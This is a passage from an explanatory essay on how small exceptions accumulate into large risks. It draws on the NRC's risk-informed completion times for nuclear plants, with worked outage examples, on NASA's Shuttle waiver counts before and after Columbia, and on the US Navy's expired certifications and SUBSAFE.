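Pauly's explanation depends on people being replaced. The law professor Eugene Volokh explains how people who were there throughout can also miss drift. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), he argues that voters and officials have limited time and reasonably ignore changes that look small, while those who object to a small step risk seeming petty or extreme. A series of small steps can therefore lead to a policy that the same people would have rejected as a single proposal. Volokh writes about laws and court decisions, and he describes how a slope can occur without claiming that it always will. An engineer who objects to a fortieth exception runs much the same risk of seeming petty or extreme.

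The nuclear rules build some of this tolerance into the test. If an increase in frequency is too small or too uncertain for anyone to reasonably conclude that the frequency has changed, NEI treats the effect as negligible. This is sensible for one change, since owners would otherwise have to prove that the frequency had not increased at all. But over a long series of changes, such increases, like the turns of the self-torturer's dial, can add up unnoticed.

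### When the baseline should move

Keeping the original baseline can also be a mistake, because the original estimate may have been wrong or may never have been made. When the NRC licensed the older plants, it sorted accidents into broad frequency classes and assumed equipment failures without estimating how likely they were. An owner who wanted to add up all changes since licensing would first have to reconstruct the original plant in a modern risk model. Even where an original estimate exists, better data and faster computers can show that it was wrong.

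A new method of analysis can hide an increase in risk. Suppose the original design has a risk of 100 by the old method and 80 by a better one. Today's plant, with its exceptions, has a risk of 95 by the better method. Someone who compares 95 with the old 100 will conclude that the plant is safer than its designers intended. By the better method, the exceptions have raised the risk from 80 to 95, or almost 19 per cent. The NRC warned of this in 1998, when it explained why owners should not be free to revise their methods of analysis unchecked. According to the NRC's 2026 proposal, its staff had concluded in 1997 that the calculations before and after a change must use the same method. The proposal would let owners adopt some new methods without a separate review of each, provided the NRC had approved their programme for checking models, so using the same method for both calculations would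 matter more.

A baseline update is justified when the estimate for the same design changes, as in the example's move from 100 to 80. Moving the baseline from 80 to 95 would absorb the exceptions, because that increase came from changes to the plant. Analysts can separate the two kinds of change by applying the new method to the original design with every exception removed. The result is the new baseline, and any further difference stays on the account.

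The size of the allowance needs a separate decision. If the better method had put the original design at 200 instead of 80, an allowance of 10 per cent would have grown from 10 to 20 just as the plant turned out to be twice as dangerous as people had thought. An organisation that learns this should set the allowance afresh.

Physical improvements are harder to classify. Suppose a plant with a calculated dose of 100 rem and a limit of 300 installs better filters, and the dose falls to 50. Under the 1999 rule, the next change may add up to 25 rem without approval, so a return to 100 would need approval. Some who commented on the rule complained about this. A moving baseline locks in improvements, which protects the public but gives owners less reason to make them. If the baseline stays at the original design, owners can use the added margin for later exceptions. Either policy is defensible,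 but an organisation has to apply the same one to increases and reductions. If it raises the baseline after exceptions but doesn't lower it after improvements, the baseline can only rise.

People often offer a period without accidents as new knowledge that justifies making an exception permanent. For rare accidents, such a period is almost no evidence that the exception is safe. If an exception raises the frequency of an accident from once in 10,000 years to once in 1,000, the chance of ten years without an accident falls only from 99.9 to 99.0 per cent. The organisation would need a test or analysis that could have shown the exception to be dangerous.

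## How nuclear plants limit the risk of equipment out of service

A broken generator raises a nuclear plant's risk only until it is repaired, while a design change can raise it for decades. US plants can track temporary increases with a running total of calculated risk, much like the running total of hours that San Onofre proposed in 1986. Engineers call this configuration risk management because the risk depends on the plant's configuration, meaning which equipment is in service at a given moment.

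### Fixed completion times

Plants began with fixed limits, called completion times, on how long equipment could be out of service. Palo Verde and San Onofre, for example, once had 72 hours for a generator. In April 2006, Robert Tjader of the NRC staff told members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards that engineers had set the original times by judgement, considering one system at a time (NRC, *Official Transcript of Proceedings*, 2006). A plant with a generator and a cooling pump out of service could therefore be within both time limits, even if losing both was far more dangerous than losing either alone.

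An owner who could not finish a repair in time used to ask the NRC not to enforce the time limit. Tjader said that owners supported these requests with risk arguments and that the staff approved them more often than not. He concluded that calculated time limits would change little except to spare both sides the paperwork. This understates the change, because owners now decide without asking anyone but also accept a numerical limit on risk, which the old requests did not have. An extension is strictly no longer an exception, but it still works like one because the risk it adds counts against an allowance.

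### Risk-informed completion times

Two industry documents define the scheme: NEI 06-09-A, from the Nuclear Energy Institute, sets out the method, and TSTF-505 is a template for writing it into a plant's licence. The NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation*, which the staff adapt for each plant that applies, explains how the two work together. The fixed time, seven days in the template's example, stays in the licence as a "front stop". When it runs out, the owner may keep the reactor running for a longer, calculated period, the risk-informed completion time, which cannot exceed a "back stop" of 30 days. If the owner has not restored the equipment when the calculated time ends, the reactor must be in hot standby within six hours and in cold shutdown within 36.

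The calculation starts from the plant's probabilistic risk assessment. Staff enter the equipment that is out of service into a computer tool, often called a risk monitor, which gives the core damage frequency for that combination. The charge is again the added frequency multiplied by the length of the outage:

added probability of core damage = (frequency now − zero-maintenance frequency) × hours ÷ 8,760

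The 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The zero-maintenance frequency assumes that every component in the model is available. The NRC's *Maintenance Risk Assessment and Risk Management Significance Determination Process* (2026), a manual for inspectors, distinguishes it from the plant's ordinary baseline, which includes an average year's maintenance outages. A plant that often had equipment out of service would have a higher ordinary baseline, so each new outage would seem to add less risk. The zero-maintenance figure does not rise with outages, but it does rise when a permanent change makes the plant riskier and the owner updates the model, so the scheme still has the problem of the moving baseline.

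The tool calculates the frequency for the whole combination of equipment out of service, so it counts the joint risk of barriers that back each other up, as long as the model includes the connection between them.

Owners make the same calculation for large early release, an accident in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can evacuate. Its limits are a tenth of those for core damage, and whichever limit the plant reaches first applies.

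| What the owner measures | Core damage | Large early release | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability added by the outage | 1 in a million | 0.1 in a million | The owner must take compensating measures |
| Probability added by the outage | 10 in a million | 1 in a million | The extension ends |
| Frequency at the moment | 1,000 in a million a year | 100 in a million a year | The owner may not enter this state voluntarily |
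| Length of the outage | 30 days | 30 days | The extension ends |

Compensating measures include speeding up the repair, postponing other risky work and putting equipment back into service. *Risk-Managed Technical Specifications (RMTS) Guidelines* (Pietrangelo, 2006), a draft that the industry sent to the NRC, lets owners count the benefit of such a measure only if the risk model includes it and staff have a written procedure for carrying it out. Owners also may not reduce the calculated risk by assuming that the crew will soon finish the repair.

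The limits on frequency and length cover cases that the limit on added probability would handle badly. At a frequency of 10,000 in a million a year, a plant would take almost nine hours to add 10 in a million, so without a ceiling on frequency it could run for a whole shift in a very dangerous state. Without the back stop, which ends an outage after 30 days, a component whose loss adds only 10 in a million a year could stay broken for a full year before the added probability reached its limit.

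The final version relaxed the ceiling on frequency in one respect. Pietrangelo's draft required an owner to treat the time as expired and follow the licence's shutdown rules if the frequency exceeded 1,000 in a million a year for any reason. The NRC describes the approved rule as a ban on entering such a state voluntarily. A sudden failure that pushed the plant above the ceiling would not break this ban, although the high frequency would use up the rest of the allowance within a few days.

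### A generator outage, day by day

Suppose a reactor has a core damage frequency of 20 in a million per year with everything in service and 200 in a million per year with one generator out. The fixed time allowed for a generator to be out of service is three days. The outage adds risk at a rate of 180 in a million per year, or about 0.49 in a million per day. Compensating measures are due after 2.0 days, before the fixed time runs out, and the plant reaches the limit of 10 in a million after 20.3 days.

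On day 5 a second component fails, and the frequency rises to 600 in a million a year. The plant has already used 2.5 in a million and has 7.5 left. It now uses about 1.6 in a million a day, so the rest will last 4.7 days, and the plant will reach the limit on day 9.7 instead of day 20.3.

| Day | Event | Frequency (in a million a year) | Charge so far (in a million) | Limit falls on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
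| 0 | Generator fails | 200 | 0 | Day 20.3 |
| 2.0 | Measures due | 200 | 1.0 | Day 20.3 |
| 5.0 | Second component fails | 600 | 2.5 | Day 9.7 |
| 9.7 | Limit reached | 600 | 10.0 | Day 9.7 |

The NRC requires the owner to calculate the new limit before planned work begins. After an unexpected failure, the owner has 12 hours, or the fixed time if that is shorter. In this example, 12 hours at the higher frequency would add another 0.8 in a million, which counts towards the total even before the owner has calculated it. Recalculating is optional after a change that lowers the risk and would give more time. If the crew repairs the second component on day 7, the limit moves later, to day 15.8, but does not return to day 20.3, because the risk from the two days at 600 in a million still counts towards the total.

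### Why the clock cannot restart

If the second failure on day 5 started a new clock, the plant would have a new allowance of 10 in a million. At the higher frequency this would last 6.3 days, until day 11.3, and the total would reach 12.5 in a million. A third failure would start another clock, and the generator could stay broken throughout. The plant would receive more allowance as its condition worsened, and an owner could gain time by deliberately taking a minor component out of service.

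Under Pietrangelo's draft, a recalculated limit runs from the start of the original outage. The clock resets only when the owner has restored every system that has been out of service longer than its fixed time, or when the plant has left the operating state in which the rule applies. The NRC's template has the same effect. If the time since the licence condition first applied already exceeds the new limit, the time allowed for shutting down the plant starts to run at once.

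Under the draft's wording, a component still within its own fixed time does not keep the old clock running. If the generator returns to service on day 8 and the second component has not yet used up its fixed time of seven days, the clock can return to zero while that component is still broken. The draft partly covers this gap by requiring the owner to check the combined risk whenever two systems in the scheme are out together, even if neither has reached its fixed time. If the calculated time is shorter than the fixed times, it overrides them.

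### When every outage complies but the year does not

Restarting the clock after a completed repair is reasonable, but it also resets the accumulated risk, the level in Weglian's tank, to zero. Suppose the plant has four separate outages in a year and each adds 8 in a million, which takes about 16 days with the generator in the example. Every outage stays below the limit of 10 in a million, but together they add 32 in a million. Like case-by-case review, a limit on each outage does not cap the yearly total.

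To catch this, the scheme also requires the owner to add up the charges, convert the total into a yearly average and compare it with the acceptance guidelines in the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174. For example, a charge of 32 in a million during one year equals an average increase in core damage frequency of 32 in a million a year. The guide's thresholds for core damage, which are also used for licence changes, divide increases into three regions. The thresholds for large early release are again a tenth as high.

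| Increase in core damage frequency (in a million a year) | Increase in large early release frequency (in a million a year) | Normal response |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Below 0.1 | The NRC considers the change, whether or not the owner has calculated the plant's total |
| 1 to 10 | 0.1 to 1 | The NRC considers the change if the plant's total is below 100 for core damage and 10 for large early release |
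| Above 10 | Above 1 | The NRC does not normally consider the change |

The scheme uses the upper boundary of the middle region as its yearly limit. The plant with four outages exceeds that limit by a factor of more than three. Its total core damage frequency for the year would be 52 in a million, well below 100, so the plant would have met a limit on the total alone.

According to the NRC, owners now calculate the accumulated risk at least once per refuelling cycle, and at least every 24 months. The 2006 draft allowed two refuelling cycles between these reviews. Reviewers look at a yearly average, so a low-risk year can offset a high-risk one. For example, if two outages in the first year each add a risk of 8 in a million and there are none in the second, the average is 8 in a million per year, which is within the limit, although the first year's total was 16 in a million.

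The yearly limit is also weaker than the limit on a single outage because it is applied after the fact. A plant that uses up its 10 in a million during an outage has to shut down, whereas one found to have exceeded the yearly figure has to take corrective action so that future operation stays within it. The scheme therefore doesn't stop the fourth outage while it is happening unless the owner keeps the total up to date and chooses to act on it. Pietrangelo's draft requires a log of when each extended outage began and ended, which equipment was out, how the risk changed over time and how much it added in total. A plant could use these entries to check its yearly total before every extension.

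The account also leaves out some risk because it covers only operation beyond the fixed times. With a fixed time of three days, the first 1.5 in a million of each generator outage counts towards that outage's own limit but not towards the yearly total, so the four outages would appear as about 26 in a million instead of 32. An outage that ends within three days would not appear at all, so the account does not close the gap that Medford pointed out in 1986. A separate regulation, the Maintenance Rule, requires owners to assess and manage the risk of maintenance work, but it sets no limit on that risk. The NRC explains that the rule neither prohibits nor explicitly discourages taking on maintenance risk.

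George Apostolakis, who chaired the advisory committee's group on risk assessment, doubted that the comparison with Regulatory Guide 1.174 was fair. The NRC's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Subcommittee on Reliability and Probabilistic Risk* (2007) record his point that the guide covers lasting changes to a plant, measured against its baseline risk, while the scheme adds up the risk of successive extensions. He asked the staff to explain the difference to the full committee and to consider whether their evaluation should change.

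Converting the charges into a yearly average puts temporary and permanent increases in the same units, but it does not settle whether they should share one allowance. A plant might use 9 in a million a year on extended outages and also have several permanent changes in force, each of which passed its own test. The scheme's yearly limit applies only to the extensions. Only the cap of 100 in a million on the plant's total covers both, and a plant that starts at 20 in a million is far below it.

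### What the risk model may get wrong

The boundaries between the three regions are only approximate, because the uncertainty in a calculated increase is much larger than the difference between, say, 9.8 and 10.2 in a million. Part of the uncertainty is about parameters, such as whether a generator fails once in 20 starts or once in 30. Analysts can express this part as a range and calculate how it affects the result.

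Model uncertainty is harder to express as a range. It arises when experts disagree about how to represent something, such as how often tired operators will make mistakes or how likely two generators are to share a flaw. Completeness uncertainty concerns what the model leaves out. Analysts may have deliberately omitted a hazard because they lacked a good method for analyzing it, or nobody may have thought of it. A range around the calculated frequency does not account for accidents missing from the model.

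The NRC argues that longer completion times are usually not very sensitive to uncertainty, because most errors affect the calculations with and without the equipment in service in a similar way. This holds for some errors. If the model in the generator example omits a hazard that adds 10 in a million a year whether or not the generator works, the true frequencies are 30 and 210. The charge depends on the difference, which is still 180, so the limit still falls on day 20.3. But if every frequency is really twice as high as calculated, the difference doubles to 360 and the limit should fall on day 10.1, even though the outage still makes core damage ten times as frequent.

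Omitting a risk from the model does the most harm when that risk depends on the equipment that is out of service. Suppose the model leaves out long storms that cut off outside power, which add 5 in a million a year with both generators in service and 100 in a million with only one. The true frequencies are then 25 and 300 in a million a year. An owner who trusts the model and runs until day 20.3 has added about 15 in a million, 50% over the limit, while the computer shows 10.

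Several rules reduce these errors. Owners must include fires and floods inside the plant in their risk calculations. For earthquakes and other outside hazards, they must use a model or a deliberately high estimate, or show that the hazard hardly matters. They may use only methods that the NRC has accepted. They must also identify the assumptions that most affect the result and, where necessary, compensate for them with extra measures. Managers at the South Texas plant, the first to apply the scheme to nearly all its systems, told the committee in 2007 that they made cautious assumptions where uncertainty was large. Such assumptions help avoid underestimating the risk, but only for uncertainties that somebody has recognised.

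The rules on shared faults became stricter as the scheme developed. When a generator fails unexpectedly, engineers may need days to find out whether the other one has the same fault. In 2007 the NRC staff told the committee that owners had to consider additional measures while they investigated, but did not have to shorten the calculated time. Under the later template, if the investigation is unfinished when the fixed time runs out, the owner must either include the greater chance of a shared fault in the calculation or protect the remaining equipment with measures that the calculation has not already counted. In the example, if the possibility of a shared fault raised the frequency with one generator out from 200 to 400 in a million a year, the limit would move from day 20.3 to day 9.6. An owner who chose the extra measures would keep the 20.3 days.

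### Limits that do not depend on the calculation

Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, a change must have an acceptable risk figure and must also meet the regulations or have a specific exemption, preserve the layers of defence in depth, keep sufficient safety margins and be monitored afterwards. A safety margin is the difference between what equipment can withstand and what it has to withstand.

The NRC chose to permit only small increases in risk, and only if layers of protection and safety margins stay intact. In theory, it could have adopted a more generous policy, which it considered, of letting owners drop any measure not required for adequate protection of the public if the measure reduced risk only slightly or cost more than it was worth. It chose the stricter policy because of the uncertainties and because new safety problems keep emerging even in a mature industry, a reason that in effect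 allows for incomplete models.

In the completion time scheme, the most important such limit concerns complete loss of a safety function. If a system has two trains, meaning two independent sets of equipment that can each do the job, the owner may use a calculated time when one is out, but not when both are out and the system can no longer do its job, whatever risk the model calculates. Suppose the model put the frequency with both trains out at 500 in a million a year. The formula would allow the plant to run for more than a week with no working system of that kind, based on a model that might be wrong about how much the system matters.

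This limit caused problems with the template. In March 2012 the NRC announced that Revision 1 of TSTF-505 was available, but it suspended its approval of the revision in November 2016. Most of the staff's concerns were about provisions for cases in which every train of a required system was out of service. The industry submitted Revision 2 in July 2018, and the NRC's model evaluation applies only to programmes that do not include such cases.

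Equipment that fails its licence requirements can still be of some use. Staff papers attached to the 2007 minutes give the example of a valve that closes too slowly. If the valve only has to be closed and is already secured in that position, its speed doesn't matter, and the owner may treat it as working in the risk calculation. A pump that fails its pressure test gets no such credit, because it may be unclear why the pump is weak or whether it will get worse. Some NRC staff objected to giving this kind of credit at all. It is a sensible way to make the calculated risk realistic, but it also gives an owner who is short of time a reason to argue that broken equipment still works. The draft therefore requires a written justification each time.

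### The advisory committee's questions and the scheme's adoption

In 2006 Apostolakis worried more about the risk monitors than about the risk assessments they were derived from, which other experts had reviewed. An assessment takes years to build, but a monitor has to give operators an answer within hours, so engineers simplify the model or solve many cases in advance. He asked who would check that the simplified version was still correct. According to the transcript, Tjader conceded that the monitors received no formal review like the one for the assessments, and said that the staff would examine the tools when they visited each plant. Apostolakis also warned that once the NRC had accepted a risk monitor for one purpose, owners would cite that acceptance when they wanted to use the monitor for other purposes.

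The staff spent three and a half days auditing the programme at the South Texas plant in June 2006. The plant had calculated in advance the risk of about 20,000 combinations of out-of-service equipment, and a risk engineer was on duty or on call at all hours for any combination not on the list. The staff found the programme adequate overall, but the risk model did not cover some systems fully enough, and the plant had to leave those systems out of the scheme until it improved the model. The results of the plant's uncertainty analysis were not yet available, so the staff could review only the plan for it.

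Committee members also discussed whether the fixed times were still needed. The staff had considered abolishing them but kept them, partly because a plant that found a fault in its risk monitor would otherwise have no limit to fall back on. South Texas reported that it had not found any fixed time that was too long. Another member, Thomas Kress, asked how the scheme could apply to gas-cooled reactors, which have no formal core damage frequency. Tjader thought it could work for any plant with a model that quantified the risk of having components out of service. The scheme could therefore cover accidents other than core damage, but it is of little use where nobody can calculate a frequency.

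The full committee agreed on 23 April 2007 that the requirements of NEI 06-09 were acceptable (Banerjee, *Analysis of EDO Response to ACRS Letter on Risk-Informed Technical Specifications*, 2007). The scheme has since spread beyond the pilot plants. After an application in March 2020, the NRC amended the licence of the Monticello plant in Minnesota to permit it, and Limerick in Pennsylvania also uses it. The NRC approved a further revision of the programme in December 2023 (Technical Specifications Task Force, *Correction of TSTF-591, Revision 0*, 2024).

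The model evaluation requires owners to calculate their accumulated risk but not to publish it. Outsiders can therefore learn which plants may extend equipment outages, but not how much of the yearly limit each plant uses. That figure would be the best evidence of whether the limit restrains anyone. The limit has little effect if most plants use 1 in a million a year, but it restrains them if many use 9 in a million.

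### How inspectors check the accounts

The NRC's inspectors can examine the calculations afterwards. In its inspection procedure for maintenance work, the NRC acknowledges that the scheme lets a plant spend longer vulnerable to a single failure. If an inspector finds that an owner has miscalculated the risk or skipped the calculation, the NRC's manual (the version effective from 18 May 2026) sets out how to grade the mistake. The agency extended this method to risk-informed completion times in October 2024.

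The grade depends on how much risk the owner failed to count. Suppose the owner in the example overlooks the second failure on day 5 and keeps assuming a frequency of 200 in a million a year, when the true figure is 600. After four days the uncounted risk is 400 × 4/365, or about 4.4 in a million. The NRC grades findings green, white, yellow or red, in rising order of seriousness. If the owner took no compensating measures, uncounted risk of more than 1 in a million is white, more than 10 is yellow and more than 100 is red, so this finding would be white. If the owner had taken three or more kinds of effective measure not already included in the calculation, the inspector would divide the figure by ten, and the finding would be green. If the counted and uncounted risk together come to 10 in a million or more, the inspector subtracts 1 in a million from the uncounted part before grading it.

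Inspectors also treat some errors as minor rather than as findings. An error is minor if it did not come from a fault in the risk model and a correct calculation would not have put the plant in a higher risk category or required more measures.

The owner in the example might receive a white finding for 4.4 in a million of uncounted risk, while a neighbour who correctly counted 9 in a million and took the required measures would receive none. This makes sense if the purpose is to ensure that owners count risk accurately, since a limit means little when the risk counted against it is wrong. The grading still depends on someone noticing the error. An inspector can find a broken pump missing from the calculation by checking the maintenance log, but can't use the log to find an accident sequence that nobody has put into the model.

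## Counting waivers without adding up their risk: the Space Shuttle and the US Navy

A nuclear plant can keep a running total of risk because it has a model for calculating how much each outage adds. The Space Shuttle programme made little formal use of such models, and by 2003 it had thousands of waivers for parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle. NASA could count these waivers, but nobody knew how much risk they added in total.

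### How a critical part received its waiver

Each waiver began with a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers listed the ways a piece of hardware could fail and the worst result of each failure. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988), an audit that followed the loss of the Shuttle Challenger in January 1986, explains how NASA sorted the results. A part belonged to Criticality 1 if its failure could kill the crew or destroy the vehicle, and to Criticality 1R if it had backups and the failure of the whole set could do the same. Criticality 2 and 2R covered failures that could end the mission. The parts in these four classes made up the critical items list.

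Parts on this list fell short of NASA's design rules. Each subsystem was supposed to stay safe after a failure, and technicians or crew had to be able to check that its backups worked. If engineers could not redesign a part to meet these rules, NASA needed a waiver to fly with it. Each waiver request included a "retention rationale", a case for keeping the part based on its design, tests, inspections and failure history.

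The main landing gear struts are a good example. There was one on each side, and if either broke on landing, the crew would probably lose the vehicle. According to the 1982 rationale, a strut could survive one landing with a flat tyre at a weight of 207,000 pounds and a sink rate of 9.6 feet per second. Fatigue tests had covered four times the gear's life, and technicians inspected the struts between flights. After a nut failed in drop tests, engineers redesigned it in steel. This evidence is relevant to the struts' safety, but the document does not estimate how often a strut will break, so it gives no figure to add to a total risk.

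The request then went up through a series of boards. After the Challenger accident, the programme's director gave final approval for waivers on the most critical parts. The programme kept each waiver on file, and the boards were supposed to review its rationale again if the part or its tests later changed. Some staff the council's committee interviewed were unsure of this rule or had not heard of it.

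### The audit of 1988

The committee judged NASA's waiver decisions subjective, with few formal or consistent criteria. The engineers responsible for a part's design usually wrote the case for keeping it, and they sometimes left out evidence against it. NASA had other safety analyses, but the committee found no independent assessment that combined them all before a decision. The meetings its members attended had no formal step at which a board approved or rejected a waiver. A waiver appeared to go through if no one was given a further task after the discussion, although NASA said the minutes recorded the approvals.

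These faults are serious even without considering the waivers' combined risk. The committee wanted objective criteria for waivers and recommended probabilistic risk assessment "at the earliest possible date". It also warned NASA against letting calculations override sound engineering judgement.

The committee also objected to treating all Criticality 1 and 1R items equally. NASA managers argued that they all deserved the same attention because each could destroy the vehicle. But the Orbiter, the winged part of the Shuttle, had already suffered 56 Criticality 1 failures in flight before the Challenger accident, and none had destroyed it. The committee pointed to nuclear power, where an analysis may identify several million sequences of failures that could melt a reactor core, but five to ten of them account for 90 per cent of the risk. Managers who give every item the same attention will have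 little left for the few that carry most of the risk. In 1987 NASA responded with a procedure for ranking critical items that relied mostly on judgement.

The analyses were also weak on interactions between subsystems. One committee member examined a device that removed hydrogen from the Orbiter's water. NASA's analysis listed two effects of its failure: an evaporator that cooled the vehicle would work less well, and there would be less room to store water. The member found others, including a possible shutdown of the evaporator during part of the descent. The analyses usually stopped at the first knock-on failure, so reviewers who relied on them could have waived requirements in two subsystems without noticing that one protected the other, as with the three barriers in the earlier example.

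The committee proposed another kind of limit for the rules that decide whether a launch may go ahead. NASA was waiving an average of two of these rules per launch. The committee wanted a list of rules that nobody could waive, which would include most of them, and a short separate list for special cases. This kind of limit determines which exceptions are possible without requiring an estimate of their combined risk.

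### How accepted risks dropped out of sight

In 1999, after Shuttle flight STS-93 had a short circuit and an engine leak, NASA appointed a team of its own staff and outside experts to examine the programme. NASA's *Space Shuttle Independent Assessment Team* (2000) reported that more than 500 waivers had applied to that flight, many of them dating from 1988. The list of waivers and deviations filled 350 pages.

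The team was more troubled by what happened to waivers after approval than by their number. Managers held a flight readiness review before each launch, but nobody briefed them on waivers the programme had already approved. The team concluded that this made the accepted risks "invisible" to the people deciding whether to fly. Managers could consult a database, but it was hard to search. When the team tried to find out whether the engine repair behind the leak had needed a waiver, a search for the relevant test found nothing. The team recommended that the programme review every waiver before every flight.

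So NASA had a kind of register, but did not use it in the most important decision. Its entries could also be out of date. The repair used metal pins to plug damaged tubes in the engine, and the pins sometimes shot out the first time the engine fired. The team found only three of ten known cases in the problem database. The team estimated the chance of a pin coming loose at about one in ten, but nobody had used that figure to update the official risk rating.

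The team also identified 76 regions of the Orbiter where the wiring compromised the redundancy of its systems. In six of them, damage to the wires in one place would shut down all three main engines. A reviewer who considers one engine part at a time is unlikely to notice this common cause of failure.

Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven crew members. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that no office or person in the programme's management was responsible for a risk assessment of the whole Shuttle. Since 2001 the programme had not required Boeing, which analysed the Orbiter's hazards, to look beyond individual subsystems. In the board's view, NASA had made little or no progress towards an integrated analysis in two decades.

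The Shuttle programme also controlled the schedule, the budget, the technical requirements and the waivers. The board wanted an independent engineering authority with the sole power to grant waivers, funded directly by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. This authority would also analyse hazards across the whole vehicle.

### What the published counts include

NASA then spent two years reviewing its waivers. *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* (Kelly, 2005) reported that the total had fallen from nearly 6,000 to about 500. *NASA Internal Memo From Wayne Hale* (Hale, 2005), a message to staff from the programme's deputy manager, described the fall as "over 5,000 to less than 500". Two months earlier, *Backstop* (Morring, 2005) had reported about 300 waivers on the Shuttle Discovery as it prepared for the next flight. These figures and the earlier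 ones count different things.

| Date | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the Challenger accident | 2,369 | Criticality 1 and 1R items | National Research Council |
| November 1987 | 4,686 | The same classes, after a full reassessment under new rules | National Research Council |
| 1999 | Over 500 | Waivers that applied to one flight | NASA |
| 2003 | 5,396 | All entries on the critical items list | Columbia Accident Investigation Board |
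| 2003 | 4,222 | Entries in Criticality 1 and 1R | Columbia Accident Investigation Board |
| 2003 | 3,233 | Criticality 1 and 1R entries with waivers | Columbia Accident Investigation Board |
| 2003 | 1,672 | Waivers for flaws in critical systems | Kelly |
| 2003 | Nearly 6,000 | All waivers in the programme | Kelly |
| April 2005 | About 300 | Waivers on Discovery for its next flight | Morring |
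| June 2005 | About 500 | All waivers left in the programme | Kelly |

The board added that more than 36 per cent of the 3,233 waivers, or over 1,160, had gone ten years without a review. That figure measures neglect, but not whether the neglected waivers were dangerous.

Most of the other figures are consistent. The 3,233 waivers are presumably part of the total of nearly 6,000, which also covered less critical requirements. The figure of 1,672 is harder to reconcile with the board's 3,233, because it is only about half as large but is also meant to describe critical systems in 2003. Kelly's newspaper, *Florida Today*, may have counted a narrower class of parts, or counted a document that covered several parts as one waiver, but neither source explains the difference.

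Kelly also wrote that the 1,672 waivers were twice as many as at the time of the Challenger accident. At least part of the doubling may come from the way NASA counted, rather than from greater carelessness. The number of Criticality 1 and 1R items had almost doubled by late 1987, when NASA reassessed the whole Shuttle, began to analyse identical components separately and included pressure vessels for the first time. Some of the new entries were real discoveries, but others described the same hardware in more detail.

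The size of the 2005 reduction also depends on which waivers are counted. The programme's total fell by about 90 per cent. If the two sources counted in the same way, the number that applied to a single flight fell by roughly 40 per cent, from over 500 in 1999 to about 300 in 2005.

### The number of waivers and their weight

The total could fall so far because many of the waivers had no bearing on the next launch. Kelly reports that reviewers removed hundreds of waivers for parts that no longer flew, along with duplicates and waivers for equipment that had since been redesigned. A single type of problem could produce hundreds of waivers. *Independent Safety Group Tackles Launch Waivers for Discovery's Flight* (Malik, 2005) describes a 1970s rule that required a waiver for every item that gave off electromagnetic interference, which Hale pointed out would include a wristwatch. An engineer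 also wiped a smudge off a seal before asking the designers, which technically required a waiver.

Deleting a waiver for a part that no longer flies does not make the vehicle safer. Even when all the waivers still apply, their number can be a poor guide to their combined risk. Suppose a vehicle has 500 waivers in force. Ten of them each add 10 in a million to the chance of losing the vehicle on a flight, and the other 490 each add 0.01 in a million. If the risks are separate, the total is 104.9 in a million. Removing 450 of the small ones would cut the count by 90 per cent but the added risk by only about 4 per cent, while removing the ten large ones would cut the count by 2 per cent and the added risk by about 95 per cent.

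A count can also rise when nothing has become more dangerous. Under the new rules of 1986, the number of Criticality 1 and 1R items in the main engines' turbomachinery went from 8 to 67. Hale similarly defended NASA by arguing that it had more waivers than other organisations because its requirements were more exacting. This is a good reason not to compare totals between organisations, but it does not excuse the waivers. Hale conceded that managers had granted too many waivers that lasted for the life of the programme, and that in too many cases the schedule was the only reason for accepting a risk that nobody had quantified. A simple total gives each of these waivers the same weight as the smudge on the seal.

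The accident board did not always distinguish the number of waivers from the amount of risk. It wrote that risk, "as represented by the number of critical items list and waivers", had grown substantially. The risk may well have grown, but the number of waivers is weak evidence of that. One board member was more measured in a 2003 interview with TIME, calling the waivers "a pretty deep stack" but saying that many were legitimate.

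The count is still worth keeping because it shows how much managers have to read. Nobody can keep 6,000 waivers in mind before a launch, and Hale thought that the programme's management could effectively review fewer than 500. But a cap on the number of waivers would be a bad risk budget, because managers could stay under it by merging many departures into one waiver, and ten grave waivers would count the same as ten trivial ones.

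NASA also moved the power to grant waivers from the Shuttle programme to an independent authority under the agency's chief engineer, Rex Geveden. Within the programme, Hale asked three questions about each request. Could engineers bring the part back into compliance? If not, was there a technical case that it was safe, at least for a limited time? And was the requirement out of date? These are good questions for case-by-case review, and the second rules out inconvenience as a sufficient reason, but none requires comparing the new waiver with those already in force.

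### Expired certifications on Navy ships in Japan

The US Navy had a similar problem with its crews. In June 2017 the destroyer *Fitzgerald* collided with a container ship off Japan, and seven sailors died. In August the destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten died. Both ships were based in Japan.

Navy crews hold separate certifications for seamanship, air warfare and other kinds of work, and each one lapses unless the crew requalifies. John Pendleton of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, testified in September 2017 that 37 per cent of the warfare certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired as of June. Over two-thirds of those were at least five months out of date. The expired share had grown more than fivefold since a GAO report in 2015. Ships based in the United States had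 set periods for training, but those in Japan had to fit it in between operations.

The Navy covered the gaps with risk assessment and mitigation plans, which worked much like waivers and set out how a ship would manage without a current certification. A single plan can be reasonable, since the ship is needed at sea and the crew may have passed the same test recently. But when every ship has the same busy schedule, the same reason will justify the next plan too. The Navy's review, published later that year, concluded that the risks had accumulated gradually and that people had stopped recognising them.

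The GAO's figure is also a count, and it gives a lapsed air warfare certification the same weight as one in seamanship, though seamanship matters far more for avoiding collisions. But unlike the Shuttle's totals, it is a percentage. It shows that 37 per cent of these crews' certifications had lapsed, whereas a total such as 6,000 waivers doesn't show how many requirements remain in force. Regular percentages of this kind would have shown the trend without any risk model.

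### Strict review in the submarine force

The Navy's submarine force, by contrast, had kept exceptions rare for decades. SUBSAFE, its programme for preventing submarines from flooding and helping them recover if they do, began two months after the *Thresher* sank in 1963. The Navy limited how deep a submarine could go and how it could manoeuvre until it had passed an independent recertification. These limits gave commanders an immediate reason to finish the safety work.

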